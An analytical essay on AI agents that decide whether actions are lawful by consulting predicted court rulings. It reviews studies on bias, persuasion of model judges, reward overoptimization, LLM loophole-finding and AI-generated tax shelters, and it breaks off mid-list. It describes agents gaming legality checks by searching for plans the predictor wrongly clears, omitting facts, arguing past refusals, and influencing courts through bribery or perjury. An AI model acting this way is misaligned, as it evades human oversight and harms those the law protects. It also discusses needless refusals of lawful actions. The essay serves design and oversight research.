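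The comparison includes little data from human judges. With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight would have seen each version, and all of them decided the same unusual case. In his 2026 lecture, Posner said that the defendant's attributes influenced the judges only marginally.

He also described a follow-up on choice of law, the question of which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

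Judges' errors would be a problem for an agent even if its predictor were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a rule clearly permits an action, but 30% of judges would misapply it and rule the action illegal. The predictor would correctly forecast a 30% risk, and an agent with a 20% threshold would refuse or ask, even though the action is legal. The agent couldn't tell from the forecast alone whether the risk came from judges' errors or from unclear law.

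### 123 retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, seems to point the other way. It compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, which involved rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers take this closeness as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

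That comparison is easier to win than it sounds. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always answers 9 years is a year too high by this standard, but it still beats the typical judge because its answer doesn't vary.

The average is also a doubtful measure of the correct sentence, as the researchers acknowledge by calling it a conservative benchmark. If judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches them is too harsh as well. The study suggests that a model's own judgment can come close to the courts' average sentence when the law gives judges a range, but it doesn't show which sentence any one judge would give.

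Language models and jurors can depart from the textbook test for negligence in the same way. Most scholars think that whether it was negligent to skip a precaution should depend mainly on what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. In research that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss in their workshop proceedings, jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was, and so did language models. Suppose a company's agent is deciding whether to fit delivery robots with a $5 reflector that none of its competitors use. The textbook test might well require the reflector, but the model's own opinion might be that it was unnecessary, and a jury might be forecast to agree, so comparing the opinion with the forecast would not reveal the problem.

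### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Many things that help predict rulings are not legal reasons. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reviews evidence that more attractive defendants received less severe outcomes in criminal cases, and that asylum officials were less likely to approve an application if they had just approved another. Judges' surnames alone predicted Strasbourg rulings better than chance. If the law were only a prediction of rulings, these facts would be part of it, and the validity of an asylum claim could depend on whether the official had just approved a different one.

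O'Keefe and colleagues reject one kind of forecast as a guide to the law, using an example from the law professor Stephen Sachs. A federal judge predicting how a state's highest court would rule on state law (an "Erie guess") should not base the prediction on the court's swing justice being easily bribed. The forecast might be excellent, but it has nothing to do with what state law requires.

A designer could extend this principle by deconfounding the predictor, as Santosh and his colleagues did, so that it ignores any feature a judge would be unwilling to cite in a published opinion. Any accuracy lost this way would have come from influences the agent should ignore anyway.

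Leaving out judges' names won't stop a predictor from learning to favor sympathetic defendants if most judges favor them. The designer could test for this by changing only who the parties are. Suppose the predictor puts the risk of an adverse ruling at 15% when a charity's agent plans to give away donated medicines without a license, but at 70% when a discount wholesaler's agent plans to do the same. The gap shows that the forecast depends heavily on who is acting. It doesn't show whether that is legitimate, because the licensing statute might exempt charities. Somebody has to read the statute to find out, so even this check on a predictor requires legal reasoning.

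Posner and Saran would object to treating sympathy as mere bias. They think that experienced judges may depart from the rules because they can see when applying them strictly would be unjust, and that this may be part of what makes them good judges. Even if they are right, that doesn't mean an agent should count on such leniency. A judge shows mercy after hearing both sides and is publicly accountable for it. An agent that assumed mercy in advance would be granting it to its own principal, with nobody representing the people the action might harm.

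The agent's own decisions can be biased in similar ways. The workshop proceedings describe an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. This refusal could itself violate antidiscrimination law.

### Letting the agent read the law for itself

The main alternative, the agent's own legal reasoning, has become much more practical. According to the proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

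A model that does well on exams may still interpret the law badly in real disputes. Some scholars and judges have asked language models what the words of a contract or statute mean. In response, *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Stronger models have appeared since, but more capable models can still disagree with each other about what the law requires.

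Such differences can be large. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers collected 158,388 answers from five leading models to the classic question of whether someone should break a contract for a better deal if they can fully compensate the other side. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

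Under the question's assumptions, damages would make up for the loss, so the models didn't need to disagree about what a court would do. Holmes thought a duty to keep a contract was only a prediction that you would have to pay damages if you broke it, so GPT-5's advice would have made sense to him. Someone who takes Hart's internal point of view could accept the same prediction and still regard the promise as binding. A forecast alone can't settle that disagreement, so designers have to decide what the agent should do when breaking a duty only costs money.

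O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that AI agents could reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions, which is a reason to give courts considerable weight. A human lawyer with an eccentric theory usually has to persuade a client, a colleague or a judge before the theory affects anyone, but an agent could act on one immediately. Some legal scholars, known as departmentalists, deny that courts have the final say over what the law means for the other branches of government, but even they would presumably not want a company's software to have that authority.

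If the agent asks a person whenever its own reading and the forecast disagree, that person will want to know why, because different causes call for different answers:

| Why they disagree | Example | Better guide |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is clear, but some judges misapply it | A routine choice-of-law question | The rule |
| The rule is clear, but judges favor one of the parties | The charity's medicines, if the statute has no exemption | The rule |
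| The rule is unclear, and similar rulings point one way | The trampoline as "landscaping" | The forecast |
| Courts have settled the question, and the agent thinks they got it wrong | An agent that rejects a leading precedent | The precedent |

The agent may misjudge which of these situations it is in. An agent with an eccentric reading of a rule would probably conclude that the rule is clear and the judges are mistaken. An agent should therefore never override an unfavorable forecast on that ground without a person's approval. If its own reading prohibits an action that the forecast would allow, it can safely refuse in the meantime.

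### Why the agent needs reasons

An agent that relied on forecasts alone could not sort disagreements in this way, because a probability doesn't reveal what produced it. According to the workshop proceedings, people also need to understand an agent's rationale in order to contest its decision or work out who is liable for it.

Reasons also help with the next decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who use past cases to decide new ones. When precedent supports more than one answer, judges choose on grounds such as justice or policy, and the reasons they give guide whoever decides the next case. The retailer can't tell from a 55% risk on the contract claim whether to copy fewer prices, stop using an account or ask the competitor for permission.

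Argument graphs are one way to provide reasons. They represent each legal argument as a symbol and link it to the conclusions it supports or undermines, so a reader can check each step of the case and see its legal source. According to the proceedings, researchers have applied them to US trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers are still working on combining these graphs with language models.

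A clear argument for a decision may not be the real reason for it, as with GPT-5.4's arguments about free expression. The proceedings cite research finding that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. Posner calls the published version the "official story" of law and points out that AI models learn from it without access to the motives behind it. A system trained on judicial opinions could therefore learn to write convincing justifications for conclusions it reached in some other way.

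Hart faced the same problem with human judges, who might decide on a hunch and then pick a rule to fit. He thought a rule could guide people without their consciously reasoning from it first, just as a chess player can follow the rules without thinking about them. He looked instead at whether they justify the action by the rule when challenged, follow it on other occasions, and criticize departures from it, including their own. He admitted that these tests can fail, but did not accept that they always do.

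Overseers could test an agent in the same way. For example, a landlord's agent might justify keeping a deposit by saying that the lease requires 30 days' written notice and the tenant gave only 28. The overseers could give it a case in which the landlord gave only 28 days' notice. If the agent says that 28 days is close enough, and nothing in the lease or the law explains the difference, the notice rule was probably not its reason for keeping the deposit.

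## What happens when an agent searches for actions the predictor will pass

In the studies of court prediction, researchers chose the cases that the predictor was tested on, but an agent with a goal chooses which plans to submit. If it can see the predictor's answers, it can change a detail of a failed plan and try again, and it may end up with exactly the plans that the predictor wrongly passes. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to break the law and is only picking the most profitable plan that passes.

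### Reward, test and check

A developer could use a predictor to reward an agent during training, to test the agent before release, or to check each action before the agent takes it.

When the predictor is used as a training reward, it scores the agent's actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to score higher. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, January 2023) took a step toward this with cases about fiduciary duty, which requires people such as trustees and investment advisers to act in someone else's interest. Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions that mentioned a breach of this duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model then broke each opinion into steps, each consisting of a situation, an action somebody took, and a "legal reward", which recorded whether the court's view of the action was positive, negative or unsure. After filtering,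 just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

Nay then gave several models only the situation and the action and had them predict the court's view. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then its latest model, was right 78% of the time. The previous version scored 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 scored 27%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

Current models would probably do better, but the labels were doubtful. The model that scored 78% had also written them, and paralegals had not finished checking them. Some descriptions also give away the answer. In a case about a bank's retirement plan, one of the bank's actions is listed as "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", which a court is unlikely to approve.

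Nay proposed using such labels to train agents but did not try it. In *Law Informs Code* (2023), he argues that the law is a more legitimate source of values for AI than its developers' beliefs. He also accepts that every reward is a proxy for what people want. He gives the example of an AI financial adviser that makes its client rich on paper, with assets she can't sell without making their price collapse. A reward based on predicted rulings would be a proxy too. If the predictor misjudged one action in five, training would favor whichever of those errors earned the most reward.

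A release test works differently, because the developer runs it on a finished agent. A current example is LARA, which the research foundation Aithos describes in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026). LARA gives an agent a simulated office job, with email and customer records, in which it can't follow its instructions without breaking a particular provision of EU privacy law or the EU's AI Act. Another AI system plays the user and pressures the agent. Three language models then read the whole conversation and the text of the law, and decide whether the agent complied with the law.

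Aithos ran more than 3,000 of these simulations with 12 models and ten scenarios. Models' average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%. In one scenario, a team leader asked for an overview of how engaged employees seemed from their messages, which Aithos classes as a banned form of emotion recognition. Every model went along with the request in every run. Human reviewers, including lawyers, agreed with the AI judges in 96.7% of the runs.

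These figures don't measure how often agents break the law in real use, because nobody had told the agents to obey the law, and the system playing the user could read their private reasoning and was instructed to overcome refusals. The agreement with human reviewers is encouraging, but the agents had not been trained to satisfy these judges. If a developer kept retraining an agent until it passed, LARA would in effect become a training reward, and the 96.7% figure might no longer hold.

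*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) uses a fixed answer key instead of AI judges. It gives agents ordinary requests in six areas of EU law and compares the settings they choose in software tools with the key. Giving the models the text of the relevant regulation helped but did not make them fully compliant. An agent cannot persuade an answer key, but this one covers only single steps with mostly predefined options. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) takes its name from the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. It examines the full record of what agents do when finishing a task conflicts with following the rules, because an agent can break rules on the way to a result that looks compliant. Most tests of agents don't assess legality. As *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) points out, they generally record only whether the agent completed the task.

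When used as a check, the predictor evaluates each plan before the agent acts, as in the example of the retailer that wanted to copy a competitor's prices. Parts of this system already exist. Kolt and colleagues mention output filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, whose hazard categories are based on legal ones, and suggest legal databases that an AI system could query while it runs.

These uses involve very different amounts of searching. A training run may query its reward many thousands of times, while a developer might put a few dozen versions of an agent through a release test. With a check, the designers decide how many attempts the agent gets.

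### Why the search finds the predictor's errors

Let *a* be a plan, *V*(*a*) its payoff to the principal, *q*(*a*) the predicted probability that it is unlawful, and *t* the threshold. The agent solves this problem:

choose the *a* with the highest *V*(*a*) such that *q*(*a*) < *t*

The problem the agent is solving does not include *p*(*a*), the probability that a court that knew all the facts would hold the plan unlawful. It includes only the predictor's estimate, *q*(*a*), and a low estimate is just as useful to the agent when the predictor is mistaken as when the plan is lawful.

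Suppose an agent considers 1,000 ways to cut a company's costs, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are unlawful. The predictor clears 90% of the lawful plans and wrongly clears 5% of the unlawful ones, so 810 lawful plans and five unlawful ones pass. If the agent picked one of these at random, the chance of an unlawful plan would be 0.6%. But breaking the law often saves money, as when a company skips a safety inspection or doesn't pay overtime. If the five unlawful plans save more than any of the 810 lawful ones, an agent that picks the plan with the largest savings will always choose an unlawful one. If savings were unrelated to legality, its chance of choosing an unlawful plan would stay at 0.6%.

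More attempts also make it more likely that an unlawful plan will pass. If the predictor wrongly clears 5% of unlawful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 unlawful variants has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one cleared.

| Unlawful plans wrongly cleared | 1 variant | 10 variants | 100 variants | 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
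| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 100 variants, the predictor could wrongly clear only about one unlawful plan in 2,000.

In practice, the errors would not be independent. Variants of a plan share most of their facts, so a predictor that rejects one will often reject the rest. If the 100 variants fell into ten families, and the predictor gave every plan in a family the same result, the chance that at least one passed would drop from 99.4% to 40%. If it gave all 100 the same result, the chance would be 5%.

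Correlation also has a drawback. The average number of false clearances is still five in 100, so they come in larger groups. An agent that finds one gap in the predictor can use it repeatedly, and so can every other agent that relies on the same predictor. But an auditor who finds one of these errors has probably found the gap behind the whole group.

Good calibration doesn't protect against the search, because it describes an average over a particular group of plans. Suppose a predictor gives each of 10,000 ordinary plans a 2% risk of being unlawful, and 200 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated for this group. Suppose also that all 200 unlawful plans would save more than $1,000, but only 100 of the lawful ones would. An agent that considers only plans that save this much is choosing from 300 plans, two thirds of which are unlawful. The predictor still gives each one a 2% risk, so a threshold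 that accepts that risk will let through far more unlawful plans than the designers intended.

### Measured overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing an imperfect measure so hard that the measure keeps improving while the thing it stands for gets worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which score a language model's answers as a person might. To have a known standard, they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models to imitate them. They then optimized a language model's answers for an imitation's score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

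As optimization increased, the imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. When the optimization consisted of keeping the answer the imitation scored highest out of many, the true score roughly followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the optimization has moved the model from its original behavior, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the imitation's errors reduce that improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger imitations and more training data reduced the problem. The equivalent with a legal predictor would be an agent whose predicted illegality keeps falling even after its conduct starts to become less lawful.

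More capable agents can make this worse. Nay quotes research by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward, and lower on the true one, than less capable agents did. Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply once an agent passed a certain level of ability. A predictor that worked well with one agent could therefore fail with a more capable one.

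*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applied similar pressure to legal rules. The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with a regulation, a role and a score to maximize. Thirty-two came from real regulations with loopholes that lawmakers or agencies had later closed, and the researchers removed those fixes. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to score as high as it could, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found a strategy that exploited one, they added a rule against that strategy, gave no reward to strategies that broke the rule, and continued training.

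The trained model found strategies matching 61% of the historical fixes. It may have remembered some of these, because the researchers took the loopholes from public sources such as news reports. The untrained model matched 54% when sampled for the same number of answers, so training added only about seven percentage points. In another 20 settings, all in invented worlds, about a third of the trained model's strategies matched none of the loopholes the researchers planted. Some of these may be new loopholes and others may not be loopholes at all, since another language model did the matching. Stronger penalties and other constraints on the training slowed the search but didn't stop it, and each new rule redirected it toward subtler strategies.

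The experiment used written rules rather than predicted rulings. Courts can look at a rule's purpose and reject a strategy that follows only its wording, so a good predictor of rulings might stop some of these strategies. But the predictor would have to predict rulings on them without similar past cases to learn from.

### The agent writes the facts

An agent can also search through different descriptions of the same plan. Suppose the retailer's agent describes its price collection in full, including the competitor's letter telling the retailer to stop, and the predictor gives a 55% risk on the contract claim. A shorter summary that omits the letter might get 15%, which would pass a 20% threshold. If the agent's training rewarded it whenever a plan passed, it could have learned to write such summaries without trying to mislead anyone.

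As the Strasbourg tests showed, a predictor's accuracy can depend heavily on who wrote the facts and when. A predictor can also assume facts that a description leaves out. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked language models whether certain tax plans would work. The models made unwarranted assumptions that allowed faulty plans to succeed, and the researchers had to rewrite the plans to exclude those assumptions explicitly. If an agent's description omits a problem, the predictor might therefore assume something favorable in its place.

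### How far legal argument sways a model

The agent may also argue that its plan is lawful. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, April 2026) measured how much such arguments can change a model's answer. The study used 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Another model, acting as judge, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and chose a winner. The study ran about 24,000 trials with 20 model judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model as separate judges.

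Each advocate was randomly assigned a side in each case, so each would win about half the time if the advocate made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. In a smaller test with two of the advocates, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

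Another part of the study more closely resembles a check that receives an argument only from the agent. Each judge first decided the case without arguments and was then given an argument for the side it had ruled against. The share of answers that changed ranged from 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for Qwen3-32B, and was between 7% and 19% for the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

When the judge could also see its own earlier answer, with the argument presented as a reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 55% or 66% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting, up from 11% or 18%. GPT-5.1 switched less often than before, in 6% or 11% of trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute the result for Claude to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A predictor that is hard to persuade when it reads a plan once may therefore reverse a refusal if the agent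 can reply to it.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because human judges had disagreed about all of these cases. The study did not test clear violations, where models might be harder to sway. Some of the persuasion also came from legal substance. In all eight comparisons, an advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often than the same model without one, though usually by a small margin.

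But the judges also seemed to respond to something that two law graduates did not. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates are not a firm standard either, since they agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

A model can also appear steady because it can't tell which of two opposing arguments is stronger. This is probably why GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, was the least affected by the choice of advocate, even though it switched sides in 82% of trials after reading a one-sided argument. A developer would need to test the model with both opposing and one-sided arguments to notice this.

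### The search for tax shelters

Tax planning is the nearest real case, because advisers already search the law for profitable arrangements that meet a legal standard. Researchers began automating this search before modern language models existed. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, wrote a program that looked for schemes made up of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. It scored each scheme with this formula:

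deductible loss × (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the risk of an audit. To use invented figures, a $1 million loss with an audit risk of 0.7 scores $300,000, while a $600,000 loss with a risk of 0.1 scores $540,000. The program would choose the smaller loss because it is less likely to be audited. Holmes's bad man makes the same calculation, since *s* measures the chance of getting caught. If *s* were the predicted probability that the scheme is illegal, the program would do much the same as an agent with a compliance oracle.

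A second part of the program adjusted the audit rules to catch the schemes, and each kept changing in response to the other. Similarly, real US auditors changed their methods to catch a tax shelter called BOSS, but the new methods missed a variant known as "Son of BOSS".

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether language models could tell workable tax strategies from broken ones. They reconstructed 36 known strategies, 29 of them from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. For each, they wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not work. They asked four models whether it was "viable", and separately whether it was "correct", that each strategy met its goals. "Viable" corresponds to a reasonable basis, the weak standard for disclosed tax positions. The broken versions did not meet even that standard.

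| Model | Original strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

The zeros in the last column result from the study's design, because the researchers kept rewriting the broken steps until the first three models no longer judged any of them correct. Those models still judged between a third and just over half of the broken strategies viable. At o3's rate, an agent with three independent broken plans would have a 70% chance of getting at least one approved. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between the results for the two questions still shows designers that asking whether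 a plan is lawful is safer than asking whether someone could defend it.

OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also each proposed 36 strategies of their own, based on the background, goals and legal texts of the known ones. A tax expert gave full marks to 18 of the 72, including one from o1-preview that appeared to be entirely new. Other models also graded some of these strategies, and their grades correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48 for the three reasoning models).

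The new strategy earned full marks because it worked under the legal texts in the prompt. But the same three researchers later called it "probably a loser in court", in a November 2025 article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). Both assessments could be right, because a court can consider more than the texts in a prompt. For example, US courts can disallow transactions that have no economic substance or business purpose. An agent that checked the strategy only against the texts in the prompt might have gone ahead with it, even though it would probably fail in court.

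### Possible remedies and their costs

Someone other than the agent could describe the plan to the predictor. For example, a separate system could compile the facts from the agent's instructions, messages and software logs. LARA's judges read complete conversations and mostly agreed with human reviewers, which suggests that this can work, at least for agents that developers have not trained to satisfy the judges. Checking every small action this way would be slow and expensive, and it would expose private data to another system. Before the agent acts, there may also be little to read except its own plan, so someone should later compare the plan with what the agent did.

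A second model could argue for the people the plan might harm. Suttle and Lillis think hearing two sides largely removed the pressure on a model to agree with its user. But the stronger advocate still won more often in their experiment, and the agent might be the stronger advocate.

Requiring a plan to pass several different predictors helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose three predictors each wrongly clear 5% of unlawful plans. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly clear only 0.0125% of those plans, and the chance that at least one of 100 unlawful variants passes falls from 99.4% with one predictor to about 1.2% with three. But if 2% of unlawful plans pass all three because the predictors learned from the same cases, that chance rises to 87%, assuming the variants are otherwise independent.

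The errors of language models may well overlap, as in the free-expression study, where models gave consistent ratings that often differed from the students'. Even if the errors of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had been unrelated in the tax test, all three would have judged about 7% of the broken strategies viable. Combining different methods, such as a language model, a statistical model trained on rulings and a lawyer's checklist, would probably help more than combining several language models. A developer could also keep one predictor out of training and use it only for checks. Requiring a plan to pass several predictors leads to more needless refusals, however. If three independent predictors each wrongly stop 10% of lawful plans, together they stop about 27%.

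**Stricter thresholds for unusual plans.** The designers could lower the risk threshold when the predictor finds few similar rulings or when a plan is surprisingly profitable. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, has virtual agents explore a formal version of the tax rules and treats profitable sequences of actions as potentially illegal. In the calibration example above, a predictor that accounted for the size of the savings would have given the most profitable plans a risk of 67% instead of 2%.

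None of the experiments described here tested whether stricter thresholds reduce false clearances by an agent that is searching for plans. Stricter thresholds would also make the agent refuse or ask about some of its best lawful ideas, since a good idea is often both new and profitable.

**Limited queries.** If the predictor wrongly clears 5% of unlawful actions, an agent limited to five attempts would have a 23% chance of getting at least one of five independent unlawful variants through. A query limit can't protect a training reward, because training needs many queries. The results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that the limit would have to be very low. In their settings based on real regulations, the first successful strategy matched 44% of the historical fixes, the first five matched 57%, and all the successful strategies together matched 61%.

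A low limit would also obstruct honest revisions, such as when a landlord's agent removes a false cleaning charge, as the law requires, and asks again. Withholding the predictor's reasons has a similar drawback. The agent could use them to work out what to leave out of the description, but it also needs them to correct a plan. If the agent and the predictor use the same language model, the agent may be able to anticipate the answers without asking.

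Lawyers reviewing a plan can look for missing facts and consider law that the predictor ignored, but they are expensive. Each of the 36 tax strategies took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify, and many of these experts charge over $1,000 an hour. A company could reserve full review for high-stakes plans and have lawyers check a random sample of the others that passed. The sample would show how well calibrated the predictor is on the plans the agent chooses.

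Reviewers should also see the versions that failed. If the predictor wrongly clears 5% of unlawful plans, an agent that submits 100 unlawful variants will get five passes on average. A single pass in 100 attempts is therefore no evidence that a plan is lawful, but a reviewer who saw only the final version would not know that the other 99 had failed.

Companies could also disclose what their agents find. The 2022 article *Shelter Check*, by Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, proposes making tax strategies found by AI reportable. The tax authority could then examine a strategy before many taxpayers use it. Companies would have to reveal plans they would rather keep private, and the authority would need enough staff to read them.

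## Changing the court instead of the conduct

An agent whose plan fails the test can change the plan, or it can try to change the ruling. For example, the retailer's agent faces a 55% risk that the retailer will lose the contract claim over copied prices. It could lower that risk by asking the competitor for permission, or by paying a witness to claim not to remember the cease-and-desist letter. Both would improve the retailer's chances in court, but only permission would make the copying lawful.

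### Means the agent must not count on

O’Keefe and colleagues ask what an agent may assume about its own ability to influence a court. They would not want its forecasts to take into account that it could:

- bribe or intimidate judges or jurors
- illegally hide evidence from the court
- commit perjury
- persuade the president to pardon it

They argue that these means can sway the outcome of a case but don't seem to affect whether the conduct is legal. If a factory's agent dumps solvent in a river and then bribes the judge, the dumping is still illegal.

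The pardon shows that excluding illegal means would not be enough. Asking for a pardon and granting one are both lawful, but a pardon only spares the offender the punishment. Whether a means changes the legal status of the conduct matters even if the means is lawful.

A designer could build this exclusion into the question by asking the predictor to forecast the ruling of an honest court that knows all the facts and hears competent lawyers on both sides, and to ignore pardons. The predictor would receive the facts up to the moment of the action and nothing about the agent's plans for a later lawsuit. Testers could then check whether the agent's power over the proceedings affects the forecast by comparing pairs of cases that differ only in that power, such as whether the agent controls the server logs.

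Some past defendants won because they lied or destroyed documents, and nobody found out. A developer can remove judgments from the training data if courts later set them aside for fraud, but the undiscovered cases will stay and make some unlawful conduct look safer than it is.

If a developer rewards the agent based on a forecast made before it acts, a bribe it pays later can't raise its reward. Rewarding the agent for winning real lawsuits would reinforce whatever won them, including tampering. Retraining the predictor on the agent's own lawsuits would bring back part of the problem, because a ruling won by perjury would count as evidence that the conduct was lawful.

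None of this prevents the agent from paying a bribe. To prevent that, the legality test has to cover the bribe as a separate action, and the bribe should easily fail it.

### Better lawyers, settlements and test cases

Lawful influence is harder to classify.

| Means | Usually lawful? | Does it make the conduct lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing a judge | No | No |
| Obtaining a pardon | Yes | No |
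| Hiring a better lawyer | Yes | No, but the lawyer may show that it was lawful all along |
| Settling with the victim | Yes | No |
| Winning a test case | Yes | Yes, once the court has ruled |
| Persuading the legislature to change the statute | Yes | Yes, once the change takes effect |

A good lawyer may find a valid defense that a poor one would miss, and the agent should take that defense into account. But a good lawyer may also win because the other side has no lawyer. Lera and colleagues point out that in routine cases in US state courts, companies that file many lawsuits often face people who represent themselves. If a landlord would lose 90% of the time against a tenant with a lawyer and 50% of the time against one without, the legality test should use the 90%, so the question has to specify competent lawyers on both sides.

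Settlements can compensate victims, and an agent should be free to offer them. They become a problem when a company uses them to shape the record of judgments. Lera and colleagues note that companies that are often in court can choose which disputes to pursue to judgment. A company might have 100 similar disputes and be in the wrong in 60 of them. It could settle 55 of those 60 and fight the other 45 cases, winning 40 and losing five. A predictor would then be trained on judgments in which the company won 89% of the time, although it broke the law in most of the disputes. The company would have committed no fraud, but its agent would get favorable forecasts for the same conduct.

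A test case is a lawsuit that someone brings or defends mainly to get a ruling on a point of law. Civil rights groups have long chosen plaintiffs and courts carefully for this purpose. Such a ruling changes what the law requires, or at least settles it, so an agent may rely on it afterward but shouldn't act beforehand on the expectation of winning. A person should decide whether to bring the case, because agents could bring far more test cases than civil rights lawyers ever have. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects agents to use courts to pursue their goals. They can't currently sue in their own name, but he notes that they could get humans to help, and that several platforms already let agents hire people.

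Kolt also considers agents that help to write or enforce the law. An agent with influence over cryptocurrency rules might loosen them to remove obstacles to its own transactions. The new rules would be valid law, so a perfect predictor would correctly classify the transactions as legal. A legality test can't prevent this, so people have to limit the agent's role in lawmaking separately.

### Forecasts that influence rulings

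A predictor can change rulings even if nobody intends it to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Judges might respond to predictions too. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice Roberts worried in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithmic forecast might take "a great deal of courage". Kolt notes that some federal judges already use AI to research case law and draft opinions. If a judge's AI assistant and the agent's predictor run on the same model, a forecast could come true partly because that model helped write the ruling.

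One of the examples in the 2020 paper, a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, shows what retraining does in this situation. In a version about courts, judges who had seen no forecast would rule against the defendant in 70% of cases of a certain kind. A published forecast moves them slightly in its direction:

share of rulings against the defendant = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

The first predictor has no information and forecasts a 50% chance that a defendant will lose, so the judges rule against 70% of defendants. After retraining, it forecasts 70%, and the share who lose rises to 74%. The next forecast is 74%, and the share rises to 74.8%. The process converges on 75%, where the forecast equals the share of defendants who lose.

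Perdomo and colleagues call such a predictor performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data don't change too much when the model changes and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, each retraining reverses the forecast.

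The stable predictor in the court example is perfectly calibrated, but five of the 75 percentage points in its prediction come from its own influence on the court. On Holmes's theory, the law has changed because the courts' behavior has, while on Hart's, the judges may just be making more mistakes.

A predictor that influences judges can be well calibrated and still useless. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and others proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, but that the forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that judges follow every confident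 forecast and toss a coin whenever the forecast is 50%. A predictor that always answers 50% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Good calibration after deployment is therefore weaker evidence than good calibration on cases whose judges never saw the forecasts.

### When no new cases correct the predictor

Agents that obey a predictor also affect which cases reach the courts. Say the law allows companies to record customers' calls after a five-word notice, but the predictor wrongly puts the risk at 30%. With a threshold of 20%, this is what happens:

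1. Every agent refuses to record calls with the short notice.
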